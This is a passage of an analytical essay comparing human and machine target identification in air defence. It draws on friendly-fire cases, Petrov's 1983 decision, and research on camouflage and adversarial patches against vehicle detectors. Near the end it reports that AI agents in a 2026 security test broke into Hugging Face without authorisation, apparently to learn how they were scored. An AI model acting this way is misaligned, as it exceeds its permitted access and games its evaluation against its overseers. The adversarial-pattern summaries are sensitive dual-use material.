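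The nine missiles were also a limited test. *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) reports the objections of Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, who noted that Iraq had fired missiles slower and easier to hit than Scuds. The Patriots also failed to cope with low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but thought their short range and the need to intercept them at high altitude still made them fairly demanding targets.

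Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, including the two shootdowns, so 18% of the engagements were against friends. The average risk to a coalition aircraft on one flight was much lower, at two losses in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500.

The difference arose because friends greatly outnumbered enemies, as in the example of 95 friends and five enemies. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at about 4,000 to one and estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If Iraq had launched 900 ballistic missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had made the same two mistakes with the same friendly flights, friends would have made up two of 902 engagements, or about 0.2%. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

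The total also combines two different classification rules. Ten of the 11 engagements began with a track that the software classified as a ballistic missile, and nine of those tracks were real missiles. In the other engagement, the software classified the track as an anti-radiation missile, and Patriot hit a friendly Tornado. One case is far too few to give an error rate, though it supports the RAF board's complaint that the criteria did not fit the threat from Iraq.

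Phalanx has an even smaller combat record from the 1991 war. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DU Use in the Gulf War*, the *Jarrett*'s accidental burst was the only time the US Navy fired the gun in combat during that war. A 100% failure rate would be misleading, because it leaves out every time a Phalanx in automatic mode correctly held its fire.

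## Do people identify targets better than machines?

The Patriot crews of 2003 mostly accepted a classification that software had already made. To support their conclusion that a human must judge, the critics need other cases, in which people identified a track themselves and were right where a machine would have failed. A Soviet officer's decision in 1983 is the famous example. But most of the well-documented cases are shootdowns, because governments investigate those. The sample rule (*if a track is inbound, fast and gives no valid friendly reply, engage*) would probably have led to the same mistake in some of them, but in others it would not have led to an attack.

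### An airliner with a fighter's reply

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire. Aegis taped its sensor readings and the crew's button presses. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these tapes with the crew's testimony.

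After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate *Stark* in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, the Navy had revised its rules of engagement to emphasise that captains need not wait to be shot at before firing. An attack also seemed likely because Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines, and American intelligence had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday. The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, and flew towards the ship on its way to Dubai.

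As the track left the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy", the stricter default. The ship's identification supervisor then queried it from a separate IFF display. He selected the airliner soon after take-off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the equipment kept accepting replies from where the aircraft had started. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and a reply arrived from Bandar Abbas, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The reply was in Mode 2, an unencrypted military mode, with a code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The supervisor thought it came from the airliner and announced a possible F-14.

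The main Aegis software, which matched replies to tracks automatically, did not make this mistake. It recorded only a civil Mode 3 reply, which the airliner transmitted throughout its flight.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, one officer had a sailor check the published flight schedule, and the sailor told him there was no such flight. The room was dark, the sailor had to allow for a change of time zone, and the flight was late.

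By the time Rogers fired, much of what his crew believed about the aircraft disagreed with the tapes:

| | What Aegis recorded | What some of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Civil Mode 3 only | Mode 2, with an F-14's code |
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | Inside its airway, about three miles from the centre | Away from the usual airline path and moving to attack |

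Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found the supposed descent the most puzzling of these errors. The reports of it came mainly from a petty officer who called out updates over the ship's internal voice circuit, although his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused the aircraft's distance, which was decreasing, with its height. A Navy medical team blamed fatigue and combat stress, and suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the team's explanation the most reasonable. Another sailor clearly remembered a height of 7,800 feet. The tapes contain that reading, but from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

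The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have found the correct height by glancing at his console, but he did not look. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and that he knew those people to be reliable. The ship's large screens could not show height. Rogers was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

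Rogers was not reckless. He had announced he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off for about another minute and a half because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. One officer called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, sailors had recognised the aircraft as a regular airline flight, and their captain judged it was no threat. That captain had an easier decision, since the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

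Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. Crowe disagreed. He argued that without the F-14 report, the track would still have been an unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship and ignored every warning. A civil reply would not have cleared it, because an attacker can send one too. Crowe was defending officers under his own command structure, and some of his first public statements were badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his statements that the aircraft was diving and was outside its normal air corridor. But he was right that the default mattered. Once the crew had assumed that an unknown aircraft was an enemy, they needed evidence to clear it and had little time to find any.

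### Would the sample rule have spared Flight 655?

The airliner was inbound and could not give an encrypted friendly reply, so whether the weapon would have fired depends on the rule's speed threshold. The airliner was flying at about 198 metres a second when the missiles were launched. With a threshold of 250 metres a second, as in the earlier example, the weapon would not have fired. But Fogarty's team noted that Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots, or about 180 to 206 metres a second. To cover those F-14s, the programmer would have had to lower the threshold to 180, and the weapon would then have shot down the airliner.

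It would also have done so without a warning. The *Vincennes* sent nine warnings, but they had no effect. The airliner's pilot was probably too busy climbing to listen to the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

A better rule could have used the accurate data that the crew overlooked, for example by sparing any track that climbed steadily inside an airway and gave a civil reply. That rule would have saved Flight 655, but an attacker could have got past it by flying the same way and sending the same reply. Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along airways, and US forces had seen them reply in every unencrypted mode.

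The crew had information that no sensor could supply, which is what critics of autonomous weapons hope a human will bring. They knew about the *Stark*, the gunboats, the F-14s at Bandar Abbas and the holiday warning. All of it made an attack seem more likely, and none of it was about this particular aircraft. Their experience may also have misled them. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A sailor who had learned from those challenges might expect that an aircraft worth challenging was almost never an airliner. But airliners were common, with at least 1,775 commercial flights passing through the region's control centre in a single week that July, and ships seldom needed to challenge them.

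Gunners had made a similar mistake off Gela, Sicily, in 1943, when they fired on their own side's transport aircraft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article *Friend or Foe* (1989), the transports showed the correct amber recognition lights, but they arrived just after a German air raid and some units had not received word that they were coming. *Friend or Foe* concludes that the gunners would probably have fired even with the warning, because under stress they "saw what they expected to see".

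### A cruiser with failing IFF

The crew of the *Vincennes* did not use the correct information from the ship's main system, while the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg*, 36 years later, relied too much on equipment that was not working properly.

The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships with drones and missiles. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The ship had also targeted a third but did not fire at it.

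The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on how the crew had lost one source of evidence after another:

- The ship's IFF failed intermittently. Sometimes it showed old information, did not display Mode 5 replies, or did not match replies to the right tracks.
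- The Link 16 network had also been unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it was down for about three hours that evening.
- The crew had reduced the ship's own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the missiles left.
- A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

All of this took away much of the evidence that the jets were friendly, though none of it made them look like missiles. People made the problem worse, because the watch changed while the jets were returning and, according to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF was faulty. Sailors on the *Gettysburg* also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. They labelled the two jets "unknown", and the ship then identified the first as a Houthi cruise missile.

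The ship and the carrier had little practice together. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group, and her crew took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. Some units never received the air defence plan. The Houthis then struck back sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some returning strike jets to air defence. This surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain enough that he called his superiors. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", which means that sailors did not challenge the captain strongly enough. It does not list fatigue as a cause, although the pace of the fighting must have put the crew under strain.

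In the minutes after the launch, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that what the ship had called an enemy missile now showed as a friendly track. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." People can use this kind of evidence, which the sample rule cannot take into account, yet the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators held the captain mainly responsible. They concluded that he had enough information overall to see that the jets were friendly, and that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). They also found that his crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This judgement benefits from hindsight but doesn't depend entirely on it, because somebody on board had known that the IFF was failing, and that knowledge alone should have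 made the missing replies nearly worthless as evidence.

A weapon with the sample rule would also have received no friend-or-foe replies from the jets. It might still not have fired on them, because aircraft slow down to land and the jets may no longer have counted as fast. If they were above the speed limit, it would have fired, and it would have kept firing after the first two as other friendly aircraft came in.

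A designer could improve on that by having the software check its own interrogator and ignore missing replies whenever it finds a fault. Unlike the *Gettysburg*'s crew, the software would not lose track of the fault when the watch changed. But it would first have to detect the fault, which is hard when the equipment works only some of the time and sometimes displays old information as current.

The Navy later found that the *Gettysburg*'s IFF problem also affected other classes of ship. A senior officer told reporters that it existed "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. This is relevant to the earlier worry about many weapons sharing one flaw. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, but the *Gettysburg* is the only one known to have shot down a friendly jet. Perhaps other crews noticed the fault and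 made up for it, which would be good evidence for human judgement. Or perhaps the fault rarely mattered, because most ships weren't firing at missiles while a carrier's jets came in to land beside them.

### Three fighters over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran two days earlier, and Iran was firing missiles and drones at Kuwait and other Gulf states.

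At first, ground-based missiles seemed to be the explanation. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake, and NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* discussed the Patriot and other batteries that might have done it. A day later, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles and hit all three jets. Its three sources knew about the investigation's early findings, but Reuters could not confirm their account, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. The two versions may not conflict, since a country's fighters can be part of its air defences.

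Iran claimed that it had hit an American aircraft, but General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the losses were not due to enemy fire. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* reported that Kuwait opened its own investigation. Neither the US nor Kuwait seems to have published an inquiry. The most recent official source is the Congressional Research Service's count of aircraft losses. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that the count lists all three F-15Es as destroyed by friendly fire, which settles whose side fired but not why.

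The Journal's sources said that the Kuwaitis were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. An Army report that became public in December found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Failing to detect a real attacker may have made the defenders quicker to fire at the next aircraft they saw, much as the attack on the *Stark* influenced the rules under which Rogers fired.

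Whether a machine would have done better depends largely on the IFF. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* noted that it was unclear whether the F-15Es had theirs switched on. If they did and the Kuwaiti equipment could read the replies, the sample rule would have spared all three jets, and the failure would have been one of human judgement. If no valid reply arrived, a weapon with that rule would have fired at any of the jets that were inbound and fast. Kuwait's emergency order two months later included 24 IFF devices, which may point to a gap in its equipment, but such devices are also a normal part of the air defence systems it was buying.

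A fighter pilot may also have had evidence that a radar battery lacked. A former US Air Force pilot quoted by NDTV thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. That is true only if the Kuwaiti pilot came close enough to see the jets before he fired, and nobody has said publicly whether he did.

### Looking, missing and doubting

Seeing a target up close does not always help people identify it correctly. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. The pilots had first queried the helicopters' friend-or-foe transponders. In one mode, the helicopters were using the wrong code for that area because nobody had told their crews to change it. In the encrypted mode, the lead pilot received a brief friendly reply and then nothing. The pilots then flew past the Black Hawks, which had large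 fuel tanks on their sides, and mistook them for Soviet-built Hind helicopters. Controllers in an American radar aircraft had tracked the Black Hawks as friendly earlier in the flight but did not warn the pilots.

The sample rule would have spared the helicopters because they were flying far too slowly to count as fast. It would have spared genuine Hinds for the same reason, so this doesn't show that it can tell them apart. The pilots used their eyesight, which the rule lacks, and went from doubting what the helicopters were to confidently misidentifying them. A much simpler human error caused another shooting three years earlier, in the Gulf War. Investigators from the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that an Apache helicopter commander had read the wrong grid coordinate from his navigation system, so he thought two American armoured vehicles were exactly where ground troops had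 reported an enemy.

In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The first reports suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone due back at about the same time. That would have been a false-friend error by people, and a weapon with the sample rule might have avoided it by requiring a valid reply, if the drone was fast enough. But officials later said that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect. If so, there was no track for a person or a machine to identify, as at Port Shuaiba, and the case shows a limit of the base's radar but doesn't help compare human and machine judgement.

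The strongest case for human judgement is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the command centre for a new satellite warning system when it reported one American missile launch and then four more. He correctly told his superiors that the reports were a false alarm. The system had misclassified sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

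Petrov's decision did not involve IFF, but a rule like the sample one could be written for it: *if the satellites report a launch and their self-checks find no fault, report an attack.* A machine following that rule would have reported an attack. Petrov drew on knowledge that the rule left out. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he did not trust a system that the Soviet Union had rushed into service. Ground radars had not yet had time to confirm or rule out an attack, and he later said he had been far from certain.

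A programmer could add Petrov's main reason to the rule by requiring more than five missiles. But an enemy who learned of this could begin by launching five, and the programmer would have to think of the condition beforehand, which Petrov did not have to do.

Petrov's reasoning was also closer to that of the *Vincennes* crew than the outcomes suggest. He had an idea of how an attack would begin, and he rejected the display because it did not fit. The petty officer on the *Vincennes* was convinced that a fighter was attacking, and when his display did not fit, he reported something other than what it showed. Petrov disregarded the data deliberately and could explain why, while the petty officer probably did not know he was doing so. But in both cases a person's expectations outweighed the machine's data, and the result depended on whether those expectations were correct. An instruction to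 trust the display might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made Petrov report an attack. It would not have helped the *Gettysburg*'s crew, who already trusted their display too much.

### Why these cases give no error rate

Counting the known cases can't show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes because, as with Phalanx, almost nobody records the correct decisions. When a crew recognises a friendly jet and lets it land, there is no inquiry. We can't tell from the *Gettysburg* investigation whether American warships misidentify returning aircraft once in 1,000 decisions or once in a million.

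The 150 challenges in the Persian Gulf are a rare but partial count, because they leave out aircraft that crews identified without a challenge. None of the 150 ended with a ship shooting down an airliner. Petrov's decision is well known because a mistake might have led to nuclear war. Many other people have presumably looked at a doubtful track and correctly decided to wait without anyone recording it.

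Even the errors are hard to count. If one Kuwaiti pilot decided that a group of three aircraft was hostile, the three losses came from one misidentification. The *Gettysburg* shootdown could be attributed to the faulty IFF, the crew who did not know about the fault, or the captain who gave the order. It makes little sense to count it only as human error, because the people were judging what a machine showed them.

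The conditions differ too. Commanders tend to use automatic modes where the targets are easier to recognise or there is no time for anything else, and they leave confusing situations to people. This can make the worse identifier look better. In the following invented example, a machine makes twice as many mistakes as a person on easy cases and twice as many on hard ones, but it gets mostly easy cases:

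| | Easy cases | Errors | Hard cases | Errors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 90 (10%) | 9.1% |
| Machine | 900 | 18 (2%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 3.8% |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the machine was more than twice as reliable, although the person would do better on any given case. With different numbers, the same effect could make people look more reliable than they are. The mix of easy and hard cases in the real record is unknown, so nobody can correct for it.

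A fairer test would give crews and software the same situations, information and time to decide. Engineers can do part of this by replaying tapes like those from the *Vincennes* to a program and seeing whether it fires. But they already know that the track was an airliner, and they can keep adjusting the program until it passes.

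## Do learning systems cope better with the unforeseen?

Machine learning automates adjustments that an engineer would otherwise make by hand. If a program with written rules fires on the airliner when she replays the *Vincennes* tapes, she has to change the rules herself. With a learning program, she labels many recordings with the right answers, and the computer adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Critics say written rules fail because nobody can list every case in advance, so a program that learns from examples might do better.

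### Who chooses what

Most programs that recognise targets in pictures are neural networks. A network takes the brightness and colour of every pixel and, through a long series of multiplications and additions, calculates a score for each possible answer, such as tank, truck or bus. The multipliers are called weights, and a network may have millions of them. During training, the computer compares the scores with the correct label, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times.

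In symbols, training looks for the weights *θ* that make this average as small as possible:

*L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ cost(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)*

Here *xᵢ* is one of *n* examples, *yᵢ* is its label, *f* is the network, and *cost* is the penalty for a wrong answer. The designers choose the examples, the labels and the penalties. Training then determines the decision boundary, the line between what the network classifies as a tank and as a truck.

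The checkers program Wiener described adjusted the weights of factors its programmer had listed. A modern network also learns the factors themselves from pixels, but like any other program, it must treat identical sensor readings the same way.

The penalties serve as a default rule. Suppose the examples are 95 friendly tracks and five hostile ones, and every mistake carries a penalty of 1. A program that always answers "friend" is right 95% of the time and has a total penalty of only 5, but it is useless because it misses every hostile track. If the penalty for letting an enemy pass is raised to 50, that program's total rises to 250, while one that always answers "hostile" totals 95. Training favours the program with the lower total, so the designers still have to decide which error is worse.

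The examples can also produce a rule that nobody intended. Suppose all the pictures of enemy tanks were taken in woodland and all the pictures of friendly tanks in a desert. The colour of the ground separates the two groups perfectly, so the system may learn to use that colour and ignore the tanks. This rule would not appear in the program's code, and testing the system on more pictures from the same two places would not expose the mistake.

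### Six days of walking

Learning systems cope well with the kinds of variation found in their training examples. A programmer describing a tank in written rules would have to cover every angle, shadow and half-hidden turret. A network trained on enough varied pictures can usually recognise a tank from an angle between two in its training pictures, even if nobody foresaw that view, because similar pictures tend to get similar scores.

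The first problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the conditions it meets in use. Suppose a network misidentifies 1% of vehicles in clear weather and 20% in fog. If a tenth of the trial takes place in fog, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. In a winter campaign with fog seven-tenths of the time, the same network's error rate rises to 14.3%. Testers who recorded the fog results separately could have predicted this. If the trial had no snow, they would have no error rate from which to predict performance in snow.

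An enemy can cause such a shift on purpose. *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes the best-known demonstration, which is now several years old. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA had built a system to detect people approaching a squad, and a group of US Marines spent six days walking in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the system's robot without being detected.

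All eight Marines succeeded. The system had learned what walking people look like, and none of the eight looked like that. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and a DARPA official could hear them giggling. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached.

A much cruder program might have caught the Marines. A rule that raised the alarm whenever anything moved towards the sensor would have detected a moving box, but also dogs and windblown bags. Learning made the system more selective, which reduces false alarms but gave the Marines a weakness to exploit.

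Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is an even poorer guide to what AI can do in 2026. Six days of data from one squad is very little, and engineers could easily add somersaults and boxes to the training set. His more lasting point is that armed forces face opponents who adapt, so the next squad would try something else.

### Tanks under branches

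*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) measured how much camouflage reduces a modern detector's performance and how much of that loss extra training recovers. The researchers took a detector already trained on large general collections of pictures and trained it further on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage, 24 for each of 15 types. They then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles, which covered seven of those types.

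The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 without camouflage and 56.8 with it, on a measure that combines finding a vehicle, drawing a box around it accurately and naming its type. To recover some of the loss, the researchers had an AI image editor add camouflage to copies of the training photographs. For comparison, they tried laying plain black bars across the pictures.

| Added to the training pictures | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral | All camouflage |
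|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 | 56.8 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.6 |
| Artificial camouflage | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 69.9 |

Training with the artificial camouflage recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost. Training with the black bars recovered 5.8, even though they don't look like any camouflage that armies use. Designers can therefore get some protection without foreseeing the particular disguise, because a detector trained on partly hidden vehicles copes better with other things that hide part of a vehicle.

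Neither method helped with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline. The image editor drew it badly, probably because it rarely appears in ordinary pictures. After Stein and colleagues improved the editor with 14 pairs of pictures, the best multi-spectral score rose to 79.8, but with that training mix the score for all camouflage was 64.9 instead of 69.9. Somebody had to know about this type of camouflage and decide how much it mattered compared with the others.

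The photographs were close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicles were generally easy to see. The hard part was telling similar types apart. The seven types included the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90, so confusing two types could mean confusing two sides, but a combined score doesn't show how often that happened. Photographs of vehicles also don't show how often the detector would mistake an empty hedge for a tank.

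Armed forces often have few pictures to train on, because military collections tend to be small and secret and public sources offer little variety (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026, *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*). Artificial pictures can fill gaps, but going from artificial training pictures to real ones is itself a distribution shift. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift as particularly challenging.

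### Patterns that exploit the arithmetic

Camouflage hides the features that identify a vehicle, whereas a decoy imitates them. An inflatable tank looks much the same to a camera as a real one. A network that is very good at recognising the shape of a tank will also classify a well-shaped decoy as a tank, unless the weapon has another sensor, such as a thermal camera, that the decoy was not designed to fool.

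An adversarial pattern exploits the network's own calculations. Training changes the network's weights to reduce its error on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker can instead leave the weights alone and change the picture so that the score for "vehicle" falls. Changing one pixel has little effect, but if each of 10,000 pixels lowers the score by 0.001, together they lower it by 10. The result may look to a person like meaningless blotches of colour. To work outside a computer, the pattern also has to survive printing, distance, changing light and awkward angles.

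Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns designed to fool a vehicle detector on three real cars. They put patterns of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs and filmed the cars from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. They also tried strips on the ground around the cars. The detector's confidence that a car was there fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. The strips had worked best in simulation, but outdoors the roof patterns generally did better, perhaps because they moved with the car and stayed visible.

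The target was easy because the attackers knew everything about the detector, which was also old. In the tests on real cars, they measured the detector's confidence, not how many cars it missed. Covering the roof has some effect whatever the pattern. In simulation, a random pattern cut confidence by 29%, compared with 73% for the calculated one.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) had much less success. They printed a decal using only colours their printer could reproduce, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed the models with and without it. The decal never hid a vehicle in the 21 pairs of photographs taken at distances that matched their simulation. The success rate in simulation was 12%. With so few attempts, the true rate could be as high as 13%, so the test can't show whether the decal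 failed in the real world or worked about as well as expected.

Their simulations are more informative. Against four detectors, any object of the same size on the vehicle would have produced between half and nine-tenths of the decals' apparent success. Against another type of network, which labels every pixel, the decal succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres up but only 4% from 50 to 63 metres.

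Attacks succeeded more often in other physical tests, most of which used scale models. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 model vehicle fooled different groups of detectors 66% to 73% of the time. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for camouflage projected onto 3D-printed cars, but from a small number of pictures.

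The most striking demonstration, *FlyTrap* (2025), tested whole aircraft. It used umbrellas with printed patterns that draw a camera drone closer and closer to the person it is following. The researchers designed the patterns on networks they could examine, then tried them on three commercial drones whose software they had not seen. The demonstrations ended with the drones captured or crashed. These drones follow people to film them and do not need to tell friends from enemies, but the test showed that a printed pattern can cause a loss of control.

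The attacker faces distribution shift too, which helps explain the range of results. He designs a pattern on one set of pictures, but an enemy painting a tank doesn't know where the drone will come from, and it may see the pattern in weather or from angles that those pictures don't include. In one of the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, printable patterns tailored to individual pictures succeeded on all 24, while a single pattern meant to work on any vehicle succeeded on 42% of the same pictures.

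Woo and Lee suggest that defenders look for odd patterns on vehicles, compare successive video frames and combine several detectors, but they tested none of these defences. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences but leaves patterns printed on clothes or cars for later work. Defenders can also include adversarial patterns in the training data, but in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), attacks still succeeded 75.6% of the time against a detector with this defence. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) gives a general reason for such failures: defences are themselves vulnerable to patterns and noise that their designers did not include.

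### What drones in Ukraine recognise

Ukraine has put learned recognition on drones in large numbers, mostly for the narrower task of following a target an operator has chosen rather than telling friend from foe. As Wilson and Donnelly (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, an operator flies the drone towards a target, finds it on his screen and draws a box around it. The software then follows whatever is in the box and steers the drone into it, even if jamming has cut the radio link. They report that the United States and Germany supplied 33,000 of the modules that do this.

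Under Work's distinction, such a drone is semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen the target. The software can still make a serious mistake, such as losing a tank behind a tree and following a tractor on the other side. But it doesn't determine whose tank it is, so thousands of successful strikes would be little evidence of whether it could.

Russian manufacturers claim more for their drones. Kalashnikov says its KUB attack drone can recognise and classify targets in real time. Wilson and Donnelly doubt this, because the drone's technical documents seem to describe something closer to a satellite-guided munition that locks on to contrast in an image. Their account relies heavily on news sites and commentary, so it is better evidence of how people describe these drones than of how well they perform. Reports that Russia's V2U drone can choose its own targets are no better supported.

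There seem to be no public error rates for either army's recognition software. Low error rates would be hard to achieve in Ukraine, because both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and correctly recognising a T-72 does not show which side it belongs to.

### Puzzles and break-ins

General-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, learn from far more varied material than a single-task vehicle detector and can work through an unfamiliar problem step by step. That makes them a better test of the claim that machines can't handle novelty.

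The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tests this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the Foundation released the set in March 2026, the best AI model scored less than 1%. By September, a newer model had scored 62.7% in a like-for-like comparison, the Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

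Nobody had given the model rules for those particular puzzles, so computers can cope with some unfamiliar problems. This doesn't show that a similar model could identify aircraft reliably in a war. A puzzle has fixed rules that nobody changes to mislead the player. A wrong move does little harm and reveals something about the rules, but a weapon can't test a guess by shooting down an aircraft. The puzzle also responds to moves with enough information to solve it, while a friendly aircraft whose signals are jammed and an enemy bomber may produce identical readings, and then reasoning can't tell them apart. The largest models usually run in data centres, so a weapon that relied on one would need a radio link that an enemy could jam.

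A general-purpose model could still use evidence that the sample rule leaves out. It might connect 43 silent tracks with a jammer, or interpret a radio plea like the one the *Gettysburg*'s crew heard. But an enemy can also forge each new kind of evidence. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and a recognition program mistook the apple for an iPod because it could read the label.

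These models have also created almost the reverse of the problem critics first raised. In July 2026, during a computer security test at OpenAI, AI agents (models that can take actions as well as produce text) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) and judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

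These agents did something that nobody had planned or authorised, whereas critics had feared software that could do only what its designers had anticipated. The agents' behaviour is closer to Wiener's fear of a machine that pursues its score at the expense of what people meant by it. The agents weren't weapons, and their test was about computer security, so we can't use the incident to estimate how often a weapon would exceed its orders. It does show that flexibility can undermine trust as well as support it. A system that invents its own methods may be harder for an enemy to predict, but it will also be harder to predict for the commander who has to decide whether to switch it on.

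### A friendly reply among other evidence

The sample rule spares any aircraft that gives a valid friendly reply. A learned system could weigh the reply against everything else it detects. This ought to make a false reply less useful, but the effect depends on what the training data contain.

Take the five enemies among 100 aircraft again, and suppose one enemy bomber has a captured transponder. Its radar track began near an enemy airfield, which is 40 times as common among enemies as among friends, and it has an enemy signature, which is 50 times as common. If these clues are independent, the weapon can multiply the odds:

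| Evidence so far | Odds that the bomber is hostile |
|---|---|
| Five of the 100 aircraft are hostile | 1 to 19 |
| It came from near an enemy airfield | About 2 to 1 |
| It has an enemy signature | About 105 to 1 |
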